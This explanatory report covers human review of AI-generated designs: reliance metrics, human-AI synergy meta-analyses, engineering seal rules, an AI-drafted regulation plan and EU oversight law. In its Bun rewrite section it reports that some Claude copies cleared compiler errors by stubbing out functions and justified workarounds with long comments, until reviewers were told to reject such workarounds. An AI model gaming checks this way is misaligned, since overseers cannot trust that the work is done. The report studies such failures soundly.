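# Human review of AI-generated designs, and whether people and AI do better together than apart

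## What does it mean to review an AI-generated design, and to do better together?

In human review of AI-generated designs, a person examines something an AI system has designed before anyone builds it, publishes it or puts it into force. AI systems now propose aircraft parts, software, advertisements, tax schemes and draft regulations. People choose among them, change them, and approve or reject them. Researchers study how well people do this, and whether a person and an AI working together produce better designs than either would alone.

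In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) studied a task that includes most of what reviewing an AI-generated design involves. In the study, 156 students at an American university played the lead engineer at a consulting firm. An AI system had generated drones from off-the-shelf components, a simulator had flown them, and each student had to pick the best one for physical testing. In one brief, a fire department needed a drone to watch wildfires. The drone had to hover for a long time, carry at least ten kilograms of cameras and sensors, climb fast and hold steady in a cross-wind.

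In the largest of the three problems, the student had sixteen candidates. Design 20985 has the longest hover time, 238 seconds, and can lift 241 kilograms, but it is also the heaviest and costs $1,584. Design 16763 hovers for 210 seconds, lifts 66 kilograms and costs $646. Whether 28 more seconds in the air and 175 kilograms more lift are worth another $938 depends on what the buyer wants the drone for.

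In this report, a design is a specification of something to be built or put into force. In *A Proposal for a Formal Definition of the Design Concept*, Ralph and Wand define it as an agent's specification of an object, made from available components, that is meant to serve goals in some environment while meeting requirements and staying within constraints. Their examples include office buildings, software and criminal codes. The agent can be a machine, and they mention processors designed by genetic algorithms (programs that breed and select candidate solutions). Because a poor design is still a design, they leave quality out of the definition.

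In their account, a specification describes structure, meaning the parts and how they connect. Behaviour emerges only when the parts interact with each other and with their surroundings. Much of the difficulty of review comes from having to judge behaviour by reading a description of structure. Requirements such as "carries ten kilograms" are fairly easy to check. Goals are harder to check because they concern effects on the world, such as fewer undetected wildfires, and the effects of a tax scheme may take years to show.

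### The four acts of review

A reviewer can select one design from several, modify a design, approve or reject it, or send it back with comments. Studies often mix these acts, but they are worth distinguishing because each puts different limits on what the reviewer can add.

A reviewer who selects from a set of designs can't get a result better than the best candidate. With sixteen drones, she would have a 6% chance of picking the best one at random. If all sixteen are poor, she ends up with a poor drone unless the rules allow her to reject them all. Modifying a design removes this limit, but an edit can also make a good design worse. *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization* (2022), a survey of 70 papers on text generation, separates selecting from modifying because a person who selects writes nothing herself. An experiment can still include both. In the headline-writing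 experiment of *Harnessing the Power of LLMs* (2023), participants chose one of three AI-written headlines and, in one condition, could then edit it. They could also pick keywords beforehand to steer the AI, but this isn't review because there is no design to examine yet.

Approving or rejecting designs can raise the average quality of what people build, but it doesn't improve any single design. Sending a design back with comments can improve it if the AI uses the comments well, so the result reflects the skill of both. Programmers do all of this daily. In GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, where programmers examine proposed changes to shared code, a reviewer can approve a change, request changes before it goes in, or just comment. The reviewer can also suggest the exact wording of an edit.

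### Why a design is unlike a piece of advice

Most older research on how people use AI is about advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. Researchers count how often people switch from their first answer to the AI's (the switch fraction), or measure how far they move towards it (the weight of advice). If someone first guesses 100, the AI suggests 200 and they settle on 150, they have moved halfway, so the weight of advice is 0.5.

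This tradition distinguishes over-reliance, which is accepting AI output that one should have rejected, from under-reliance, which is rejecting output that one should have accepted. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines both by whether the advice was correct, which works well for questions such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that studies of over-reliance have mostly used multiple-choice decisions of this kind, with right and wrong options.

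There is no single correct drone design for a reviewer to check an AI's proposal against. A drone must serve several conflicting goals, so two competent engineers can choose different designs without either making a mistake. It also has many parts, so a reviewer can accept some of the proposal and reject the rest, for example by keeping the frame but replacing the battery. When the AI generates text, users may also take fluent, confident presentation as a sign that the content is sound, as *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out.

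The largest collections of evidence make it hard to tell how far findings about advice carry over to designs. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis. They classed a task as "creation" if it called for an open response and as "decision" if people chose among options or gave a number. Only 34 of their 370 results came from creation tasks. Under this definition, picking one of sixteen drones is a decision, while redrawing one of them is creation. Reviewing designs involves both, so a finding about "decision tasks" may apply to selecting a design but tell us little about editing one.

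### Counting a reviewer's errors

We can speak of right and wrong again once somebody sets a standard that designs must meet. Designs that meet it count as good, and the rest count as bad. Two rates then describe a reviewer who approves or rejects designs. The detection rate, s, is the share of bad designs she rejects, and the wrong-rejection rate, f, is the share of good designs she rejects.

Suppose an AI produces 100 designs, of which 20 are bad and 80 are good. The reviewer rejects 15 of the bad ones, so s = 15/20 = 75%. She also rejects 8 of the good ones, so f = 8/80 = 10%. She approves the other 77, of which 5 are bad. Her review reduces the share of bad designs from 20% to about 6.5%, but it also discards 8 good ones.

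Neither rate means much without the other. A reviewer who rejects everything detects 100% of the bad designs, but her f is also 100%. One who tosses a coin detects half of the bad designs and rejects half of the good ones. Only the gap between s and f shows that she can tell good designs from bad. In the advice literature, approving the 5 bad designs is called over-reliance and rejecting the 8 good ones is called under-reliance.

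### Better than whom?

To find out whether review helps, researchers compare the scores of people and AI working together (HAI) with two baselines. The human alone (H) is people doing the same task without the AI, and the AI alone (AI) is the AI doing it without people. Vaccaro and colleagues define augmentation as the combination doing better than the human alone (HAI > H), and synergy as it doing better than both the human alone and the AI alone (HAI > max(H, AI)).

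In an invented example, independent judges score designs from 0 to 100. People working alone average 60, the AI alone averages 75, and people who review and edit the AI's designs average 70.

| Compared with | Baseline | Together | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 60 | 70 | +10 | Success (augmentation) |
| AI alone | 75 | 70 | −5 | Failure |
| The better of the two (here the AI) | 75 | 70 | −5 | Failure (no synergy) |

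A press release could truthfully report either that AI raised people's scores by ten points or that people lowered the AI's by five. Real experiments produce the same pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues cite one by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone got 55% right, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. When the same researchers used the same set-up with photographs of birds, people got 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The bird result is synergy because the combination did better than either people or the AI alone.

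The right comparison depends on the alternatives. If the law or a safety rule requires a person to sign off, using the AI alone isn't an option, so augmentation is a sensible thing to measure. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (2026), for example, holds that in certified engineering, the engineer who submits an AI-generated design should stay accountable for it. If either the person or the AI could do the whole job, synergy is the relevant test, because without it, it would be better to use the stronger of the two alone.

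Many experiments can't be used to test for synergy, because nobody ran the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer meta-analysis restricted to generative AI, collected 1,955 comparisons with the human alone and found an AI-alone score for only 171 of them. With designs, the AI-alone score can also be defined in several ways. When an AI offers sixteen drone designs, its score could be the quality of the first one, the average of all sixteen, or the quality of the one that an automatic ranking puts on top. A person may easily beat the average but lose to the top-ranked design, so it matters which score a study uses.

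### Hedges' g

Experiments score designs on different scales, such as points, minutes or error counts. To pool them, researchers convert each difference into Hedges' g, the difference between two group means in units of their pooled standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their mean. The formula is

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / S

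where M₁ and M₂ are the two means, S is the pooled standard deviation, and J is the correction, roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9) for N participants in total.

Suppose in the invented case that 20 people worked alone and 20 others worked with the AI, and that scores in both groups had a standard deviation of 20. The raw difference is 70 − 60 = 10 points, or 10/20 = 0.5 standard deviations. With N = 40 the correction is 1 − 3/151 = 0.98, so g = 0.49. If the AI alone also produced 20 designs with the same spread, g for people with the AI compared with the AI alone is (70 − 75)/20 × 0.98, or about −0.25. g is positive when the combination did better than the baseline and negative when it did worse. For measures where lower is better, such as time taken, researchers flip the sign first.

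By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.49 means that the average person with the AI outscores about 69% of the people without it. The invented numbers are fairly close to the averages in *AutoAnalysis*, where g is 0.53 against the human alone and −0.35 against the better of the human alone and the AI alone.

A large g does not necessarily mean a large practical gain. If the scores in the example had clustered tightly, with a standard deviation of 5, the same ten-point difference would have given g = 1.96. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that equal standardised gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality are not equivalent for practical decisions.

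### How researchers score a design

Every number above depends on being able to score a design. Researchers mostly use simulation, expert ratings, votes, or sales and clicks, and the choice of method can determine who appears to do best.

Simulation takes few resources and is repeatable. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) describes a benchmark in which programs test AI-generated engineering designs and award partial credit according to a rubric. But a computed score still depends on human choices. In the drone study, the "best" design was the one ranked first by a formula in which Xu and colleagues gave equal weight to hover time, maximum lift, effective lift and cost. Effective lift is maximum lift minus the drone's own weight, so lifting power accounts for about half of the score. A buyer short of money would give cost more weight and might well prefer the $646 drone, which would count as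 an error in the study.

Simulators also cover only the physics their makers included. Xu and colleagues concede that students may have noticed things in the pictures that the simulator missed, such as how easy a drone is to service or how it behaves in a cross-wind. Steadiness in a cross-wind was part of the wildfire brief. A deeper problem for anyone looking for synergy is that if a formula defines the best of sixteen drones, a short program that applies the formula will pick that drone every time. A person choosing from the same sixteen can at most match the program, however much she knows about flying.

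Expert raters can judge qualities that a simulator omits, such as looks and ease of manufacture. But they disagree with one another, and they usually judge a drawing or a description, so they can miss how the finished product will behave. They may also share the reviewer's tastes. If engineers in general distrust odd-looking drones, a panel of engineers will rate a reviewer highly for rejecting them, whether or not those drones fly well.

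Researchers can evaluate a public policy by letting people vote on it. A vote measures whether the proposal is acceptable to the voters, which for a tax scheme is part of its quality. It doesn't measure whether the scheme would raise the money or how it would affect people who had no vote. Sales and clicks record what people do with real products and advertisements. But a click takes almost no effort and may come from curiosity or annoyance, and sales figures from the first month don't include returns or injuries that happen in the second year.

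Whatever they measure, most studies report an average, which can hide the failures that reviewers are often there to prevent. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss radiology and bail decisions, where a rare error can be extremely harmful. They argue that keeping people in the process may be worthwhile even if the AI is more accurate on average, provided the people catch some of those rare errors. They suggest scores that weight each kind of error by its expected harm. For a bridge or a drone flown over a wildfire, one approved design that fails in service could outweigh a large improvement in average quality.

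## How are AI-generated designs checked, changed and approved in practice?

An AI-generated design usually passes several checks before anyone builds it or puts it into force, and a different person may be able to stop it at each one. Engineers, programmers and regulators all had such a series of checks before AI could produce designs, but they differ in how early the approver must get involved. American engineering bodies expect the approver to have taken part in the design work. Under a plan at the US Department of Transportation, staff would instead correct a draft that an AI had largely written.

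### A physical part and the engineer's seal

Suppose a firm uses an AI system to design a steel bracket to hold a pump. An engineer first writes the requirements, such as the load it must carry and the space it must fit. The AI proposes shapes, and a program simulates the stress in each one. The program can discard any shape in which the stress exceeds a limit, but it can't detect that the engineer entered the wrong load. At a design review, colleagues check the drawings and calculations and ask about things the simulation leaves out, such as whether a worker can reach the bolts. The project lead can send the design back for changes or abandon it. If the part is new or critical, a test engineer then loads a prototype, perhaps until it breaks. If the prototype fails the test, the design also goes back for changes.

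For works that affect the public, such as bridges and water systems, a licensed engineer finally stamps the plans with a seal showing her name and licence number. Building permit authorities can refuse plans that lack it. Many manufactured parts never get a seal, because many US states exempt engineers from licensing if they design products for the manufacturer that employs them. Aircraft parts go through Federal Aviation Administration certification instead.

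An engineer may seal only work over which she had "responsible charge". The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the state licensing boards, defines this in its model law as direct control and personal supervision of engineering work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) quotes that definition in a position statement and says the engineer must take an active part from conception to completion, and either make the engineering decisions herself or direct the people who make them. Reviewing drawings that somebody else prepared, with no involvement in the design process, doesn't count. An engineer who receives a finished AI design and approves it would therefore not have had responsible charge, even if she checked it with great care.

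States write their own versions. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2024) forbids engineers to seal work that they did not directly control and personally supervise. According to ethics training from NCDOT (2026), the state's transportation department, the rule requires the engineer to have authority to review, change, reject or approve the work, both during the work and at the end, and to be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. The California Business and Professions Code's *Section 6703* defines responsible charge as independent control and direction of the work, and expressly separates it from financial liability.

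*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an opinion from NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, applies the idea to AI. The board's opinions interpret the society's code of ethics and don't have the force of law. In this case, an environmental engineer had to give a client a report on a groundwater contaminant, and plans and specifications for changes to a site's groundwater infrastructure. The mentor who used to check the engineer's drafts had retired. The engineer used AI for both jobs, with drafting software that was new to the market and that the engineer had never used.

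The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases, but only skimmed the plans and made a few adjustments to suit the site. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

The board held that the report had stayed under the engineer's direction and control because the engineer had checked it much as one would check an intern's draft. It still faulted the engineer for giving the client's confidential information to the AI without permission and for leaving out technical citations. The board saw nothing unethical in using an AI drafting tool for the plans, but it found that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge before sealing them.

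The principle is older than AI. The board decided in an earlier case that engineers could seal documents made with computer-aided drafting. In another case, it condemned an engineer who bought a CD-ROM advertised as letting people design highways with no experience, and who then offered design services in a field he didn't know. The board again compared AI to an intern, and said the engineer should set guidelines and constraints beforehand, challenge the output, and accept it only when she understands it and it meets both her own standards and the profession's.

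The opinion is unclear about involvement and disclosure. NSPE's definition excludes review after the fact without involvement, yet the board accepted a report that an AI had drafted and the engineer had checked afterwards. The engineer had gathered the source material and refined the prompts, which presumably counted as involvement, but the board didn't explain how much prompting is enough. The board wrote in its discussion that the AI's contribution warranted telling the client, but concluded that the engineer had no duty to do so unless the contract required it.

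Licensing boards have mostly fitted AI into existing rules. The Texas board treats AI software as a tool that state law does not directly ban. NCEES adopted a position statement in 2025 that requires engineers to independently check AI outputs before using them, and says they should document the methods, data sources and assumptions behind them. It doesn't specify how much of a design an engineer must recalculate. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors shared the statement with licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), noting that it isn't law in Idaho. The North Carolina board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) holds engineers fully responsible however much the AI did. It also requires them to keep calculations, drawings, inputs and outputs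 to show that they were in charge.

### Software, where checking moves from reading to testing

Most software has no equivalent of the seal. A programmer proposes a change, automated tests run on it, another programmer reads it, and somebody with permission merges it into the main code. A project can set rules that block the merge if a test fails or a reviewer isn't satisfied. This works as long as people can keep up with the reading, and AI has made that harder by increasing the volume of code.

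*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) described an extreme case. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and that people download over 22 million times a month. He had written it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust is a language whose compiler (the program that turns source code into a working application) rejects many such mistakes.

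The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to rewrite it. In May 2026, up to 64 copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude, working in parallel under his supervision, did it in 11 days for about $165,000. Sumner has a conflict of interest, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. He was also using an unreleased Anthropic model.

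The change added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, reading it once would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year. Sumner had to decide whether to merge it without having read it all.

Sumner did much of his work at the start. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Claude also wrote a file specifying how long the program should keep each piece of data in memory. Sumner read both and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

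For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version and two others looked for reasons it was wrong. The reviewing copies saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and a fourth copy applied their corrections. In one case, the reviewing copies caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice.

The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors. Some copies of Claude got rid of errors by replacing functions with empty stubs, which compile but do nothing. Others wrote long comments to excuse their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours without him repairing the code by hand.

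The last step was testing. Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. On one version of Linux, the suite makes about 1.39 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Once every test passed on all platforms, Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running, tried some commands himself and merged the code.

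He read a lot of the code next to the Zig original and checked whether the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies and enforcing the guide. But with a million new lines, his approval depended heavily on the tests and on the process he had set up. He could still stop the merge at any point.

The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, a temporary number left in the code cut the limit on stored long filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the new limit. In another, a line that ran in every Zig build ran only in the debugging build of the Rust version, not in the release build. The tests and the AI reviewers missed both. We can't calculate a detection rate from these 19, because nobody knows how many faults there were in total. Sumner also counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes.

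A rewrite is also an unusually favourable case. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, called the TypeScript test suite crucial to the rewrite because it could check whether the new program behaved like the old one. A team building a new feature has no old version to compare it with, and must first decide what the tests should check.

Checking continued after the merge, which Sumner distinguishes from a release. His team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and set up continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. Claude proposes fixes for the bugs that fuzzing finds, and people review the fixes. In June Anthropic began shipping the Rust version inside Claude Code, its programming tool, and Willison found signs of it in his copy.

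### A federal regulation

More people review a US regulation. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must generally publish a proposal, take public comments and justify its final rule. Before publication, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews rules it considers significant.

| Step | Who looks | At what | Power to stop the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
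| Draft | Agency rule writers and lawyers | Text, evidence and legal authority | Can rewrite it or advise against it |
| Agency clearance | Senior lawyers and agency leaders | The full proposal | Can refuse to send it on |
| White House review | OIRA | Significant rules, including their costs and benefits | Can return it to the agency |
| Public comment | Anyone | The published proposal | No veto, but the agency must consider and answer comments |
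| Final rule | The agency, and OIRA again if the rule is significant | Revised text and justification | Can change or withdraw it |
| Lawsuit | Federal judges | Legality and reasoning | Can set it aside |

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini, a large language model, draft its regulations. The department's rules cover aircraft safety, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying toxic chemicals. According to meeting notes obtained by ProPublica, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that getting a draft from Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to a complete draft ready for the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) in 30 days.

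At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He gave it a topic, and it produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking. One staffer recalled that the document seemed to lack the binding text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. The presenter said that staff would deal with invented facts. One employee took this to mean that their job would be to proofread.

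The argument for the plan is that writing a complex rule can take months or years, which delays useful rules as well as bad ones. The presenter also considered most of the explanatory text in these documents "word salad" that a machine could write. Zerzan was willing to accept lower quality in exchange for volume, and told colleagues, "We want good enough." The department didn't respond to ProPublica's request for comment, so this account of its reasoning comes from notes and attendees' recollections.

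Staff objected that writing rules requires knowledge of the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that a mistake could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. Mike Horton, formerly the department's acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. NSPE's ethics board had used almost the same comparison to explain how closely an engineer should supervise AI. It is doubtful that the department can supply that supervision, because it had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, since Trump returned to office. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought it made sense to try the tools, but with a lot of scepticism.

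Lawyers in Congress have faced a similar problem. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, which relays reporting by Politico, describes lawyers at the House Office of Legislative Counsel fixing AI-drafted bills full of wrong terms and incorrect citations. Politico's sources said this took longer than writing the bills from scratch. They also said congressional staff understood their own bills less well because they no longer had to learn the issue to draft them. The account gives no count of bills or hours. If it is right, drafting with AI leaves the people who should catch its errors less able to do so, which supports NSPE's view that a reviewer should take part in the design.

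Courts may ultimately decide whether proofreading is enough. An agency must consider the relevant factors, respond to comments and explain its decision, and judges can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or contradicted the evidence. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Jordan Ascher (2026), a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, argues that officials who merely proofread a model's output may not meet these duties, though he concedes that nobody has tested the argument in court. If he is right, officials would need to confirm the reasoning themselves, which could take about as much human judgement as an ordinary rulemaking and use up much of the time saved.

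The department has since made some of its own procedures more demanding. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), which took effect in May, requires an additional public notice for rules that would cost the economy $100 million or more a year. The department argued that any delay would be minimal and that the benefit of better rules would outweigh it. This argument is hard to reconcile with the general counsel's remarks in January.

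Outsiders can't easily tell how far the Gemini plan has gone. A staffer told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule, which was unpublished at the time. The FAA has since proposed a number of rules, including ones on emergency medical kits in airliners and medical standards for people with diabetes. But its *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists their titles and comment deadlines, not whether any of them began as a Gemini draft. By July, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) was reporting wider concern that AI would make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. In August, former federal officials warned that courts might overturn actions associated with AI, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a notice from the Society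 of Environmental Journalists.

### When the law requires a person to oversee the AI

The European Union has written human oversight into law more directly. Under Article 14 of its AI Act, companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

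The high-risk category covers listed uses in areas such as hiring, credit, education, policing and critical infrastructure, along with AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices. An AI that proposes a bracket or drafts a regulation will usually fall outside it, even when the design could hurt someone. The duties were due to begin applying in August 2026. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

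Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, objects to laws of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. These policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues from experimental evidence that they often can't. Requiring oversight may then do harm, because it reassures the public about a faulty system and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to the people assigned to oversee it. Green wants agencies to show that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit their evidence to public review.

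One reply is that approval not only catches errors but also establishes who must answer for the design, which gives that person a reason to check it and gives injured people someone to hold to account. A federal court reasoned similarly in May 2026, in a case that Ascher recounts in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026). Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency had asked ChatGPT whether individual humanities grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion, and had used its answers to cancel more than 1,400 of them. The government tried to distance itself from those answers, but the court refused to let it blame ChatGPT, because officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results.

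This case involved yes-or-no classifications, not a design, but the same reasoning could apply to an agency that adopts an AI-drafted rule. It answers part of Green's objection, since it stops an institution from blaming a machine. It doesn't stop the institution from blaming a junior employee who approved the draft, or make her better at finding errors. The threat of blame can improve her checking only if she has the time and knowledge to check and the authority to reject the draft. Engineering boards try to ensure this by requiring engineers to have control throughout the work before they may seal it. The Department of Transportation might meet Green's demand by planting known errors in Gemini drafts and measuring how many its staff find within the 30 days.

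## Do human-AI combinations beat the better of the two on average?

On average, they don't. In two large meta-analyses by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. The first, published in 2024, mostly covered AI that classifies or predicts. The second, *AutoAnalysis*, from October 2026, covered only generative AI. Results varied very widely in both, and few of the experiments in the first involved anything like reviewing a design.

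### The 2024 results

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three academic databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They kept a paper only if it gave scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified, describing 106 experiments. Many experiments had several conditions or measured several outcomes, so there were 370 results in total.

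The researchers couldn't simply average the 370 results, because results from the same experiment often share participants and so tend to err in the same direction. Their statistical model groups results by experiment and lets the true effect differ from one experiment to the next. It gives these averages:

| Combination compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
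| AI alone | +0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

A human-AI combination can beat both people alone and AI alone on average and still lose to the better of the two, because which one is better can vary between experiments. Suppose people score 60 and the AI 80 in one experiment, the scores are reversed in a second, and the combination scores 75 in both. The combination scores 15 points higher than people alone in the first experiment and 5 points lower in the second, for an average gain of 5. Its average gain over the AI alone is also 5. But it scores 5 points below the better of the two in both experiments.

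*When humans and AI work best together*, an article from MIT Sloan, the business school where Malone teaches, reports that the combination did no better than the AI alone. The data are less clear, since the estimate is positive and its interval only just includes zero. Malone called the finding that the combination did worse than the better of the two "our most surprising finding", because many people would have expected the combination to do quite a bit better.

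The loss doesn't depend on any one study. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out one result, experiment or paper at a time, the synergy figure stayed between −0.28 and −0.19. The gain over the human alone is a little less certain. Gains were larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when researchers publish their successes but not their failures, so the true figure may be below 0.64.

The average is a poor guide to any single experiment, though. The researchers estimate that 97.7% of the variation in the synergy results is not due to sampling error. They put the variance of the true effects at 1.19, a standard deviation of about 1.1, which is nearly five times the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 42% of them are above zero. Similarly, the combination beat the better party in 140 (44%) of the 315 results from decision tasks measured by accuracy.

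### Does it matter who was better alone?

Of the features the researchers examined, the relative skill of people and the AI made the biggest difference to synergy. Where people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both on average (g = +0.46). Where the AI alone did better, the combination did worse than the AI on average (g = −0.54). The AI did better than people in 249 of the 370 results, which helps explain why the overall average is negative.

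The combination's gain over the human alone was larger where the AI was the stronger party (0.74) than where the human was (0.40). People therefore benefited most from working with AI in the same cases where the combination did worse than the AI alone.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a reviewer is right 60% of the time. If she overrides it in a random fifth of cases, the combined score is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%. If the two scores are swapped and she defers to the AI in a random fifth of cases, the result is the same. Choosing between them at random always gives a score between the two. To beat both scores, she must override the AI mainly when she is right and it is wrong.

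Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to accept the AI's input. The result depended on that judgement in more than 95% of the systems they studied, because the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Their examples are the fake hotel reviews and the bird photographs. People were worse than the AI at spotting fake reviews, and the combination's accuracy of 69% was lower than the AI's alone. With the bird photographs, where people were better than the AI, the combination reached 90% and beat both.

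The original study complicates this illustration. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) had about 25 online crowdworkers in each condition label 30 items each. The researchers used scripted answers instead of a real AI. These answers were right on 22 of the 30 items, or 73%, but the researchers told participants that the AI was 90% accurate.

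The researchers also chose where the pretend AI made its mistakes. It got one of 20 ordinary items wrong, and seven of the other 10, which came from two difficult categories. For hotel reviews, these categories were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. For birds, they were two similar wrens and two similar woodpeckers. One group worked without the AI, and another saw its answers. A third group saw its answers and, on each difficult item, a note of how often it was right about items of that kind.

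The published confidence intervals imply that the 69% and the 90% both come from the third group. The synergy with birds therefore came from people who knew where the AI was weak. People who saw the AI's answers without the notes did worse on the woodpeckers than people without AI, presumably because they trusted answers they could have corrected.

With hotel reviews, participants who had the notes averaged 69%, below the AI's 73%. They had learned that the AI was right about only 40% of the items in one difficult category and 20% in the other. Since a review is either real or fake, they could have reversed the AI's answers on those ten items and been right on seven. Following it on the other twenty would have given them nineteen more correct answers, for a total of 26 out of 30, or 87%. Cabrera and colleagues think that participants who knew the AI was probably wrong still didn't know whether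 to override it. Few people can recognize a fake hotel review by reading it, whereas a person can identify a woodpecker by looking at it. This fits the explanation that people need some skill at the task to use their doubts about the AI.

The same researchers ran a third task, with satellite images, that fits this pattern less well. People alone got about 90% right and the AI got 73%, but neither the AI's answers nor the notes raised people's accuracy significantly, so synergy isn't guaranteed even when people outperform the AI. People in this task may already have been too accurate to improve much.

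A firm also can't use the split to decide whether its engineers should review the AI's designs until it has measured whether the engineers or the AI do better. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have, and she recommended randomised tests of people, AI and the combination.

### Creating and deciding

In the 2024 data, the 336 results from decision tasks had an average synergy of −0.27. The 34 from creation tasks averaged +0.19, but the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48, so the gain could be zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation usually combines insight, which people supply, with routine filling-in, which AI does at least as well as people. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision instead of dividing the work.

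A less encouraging explanation is that combinations may have done well at creation tasks because the AI was bad at them. In creation tasks, the combination beat the AI alone by 1.07 and the human alone by 0.52. In decision tasks, it beat the AI alone by only 0.22 and the human alone by 0.65. This suggests that the AI was usually weaker than the human at creation, which is unsurprising for systems tested before mid-2023. Synergy was also more common wherever people were stronger than the AI. The researchers tested each feature separately, so their analysis can't show which explanation is right. If this one is, the advantage in creation tasks should shrink as AI gets better at creating things.

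Synergy also varied with the kind of AI and the year of publication. Average synergy rose from −0.56 in experiments published in 2020 to +0.11 in those from the first half of 2023. The researchers saw this as a possible sign of progress, though slower than that of AI itself.

### How AI agents produced the second meta-analysis

The 2024 meta-analysis included no studies published after June 2023, so it missed most of the experiments with chatbots and image generators. For the second meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues built a system of AI agents that finds new papers, reads them and updates the averages on a schedule. It includes only peer-reviewed experiments in English with a real generative AI, so the scripted hotel and bird experiments wouldn't qualify. A paper must report scores for the human alone and for the combination, but it doesn't need a score for the AI alone.

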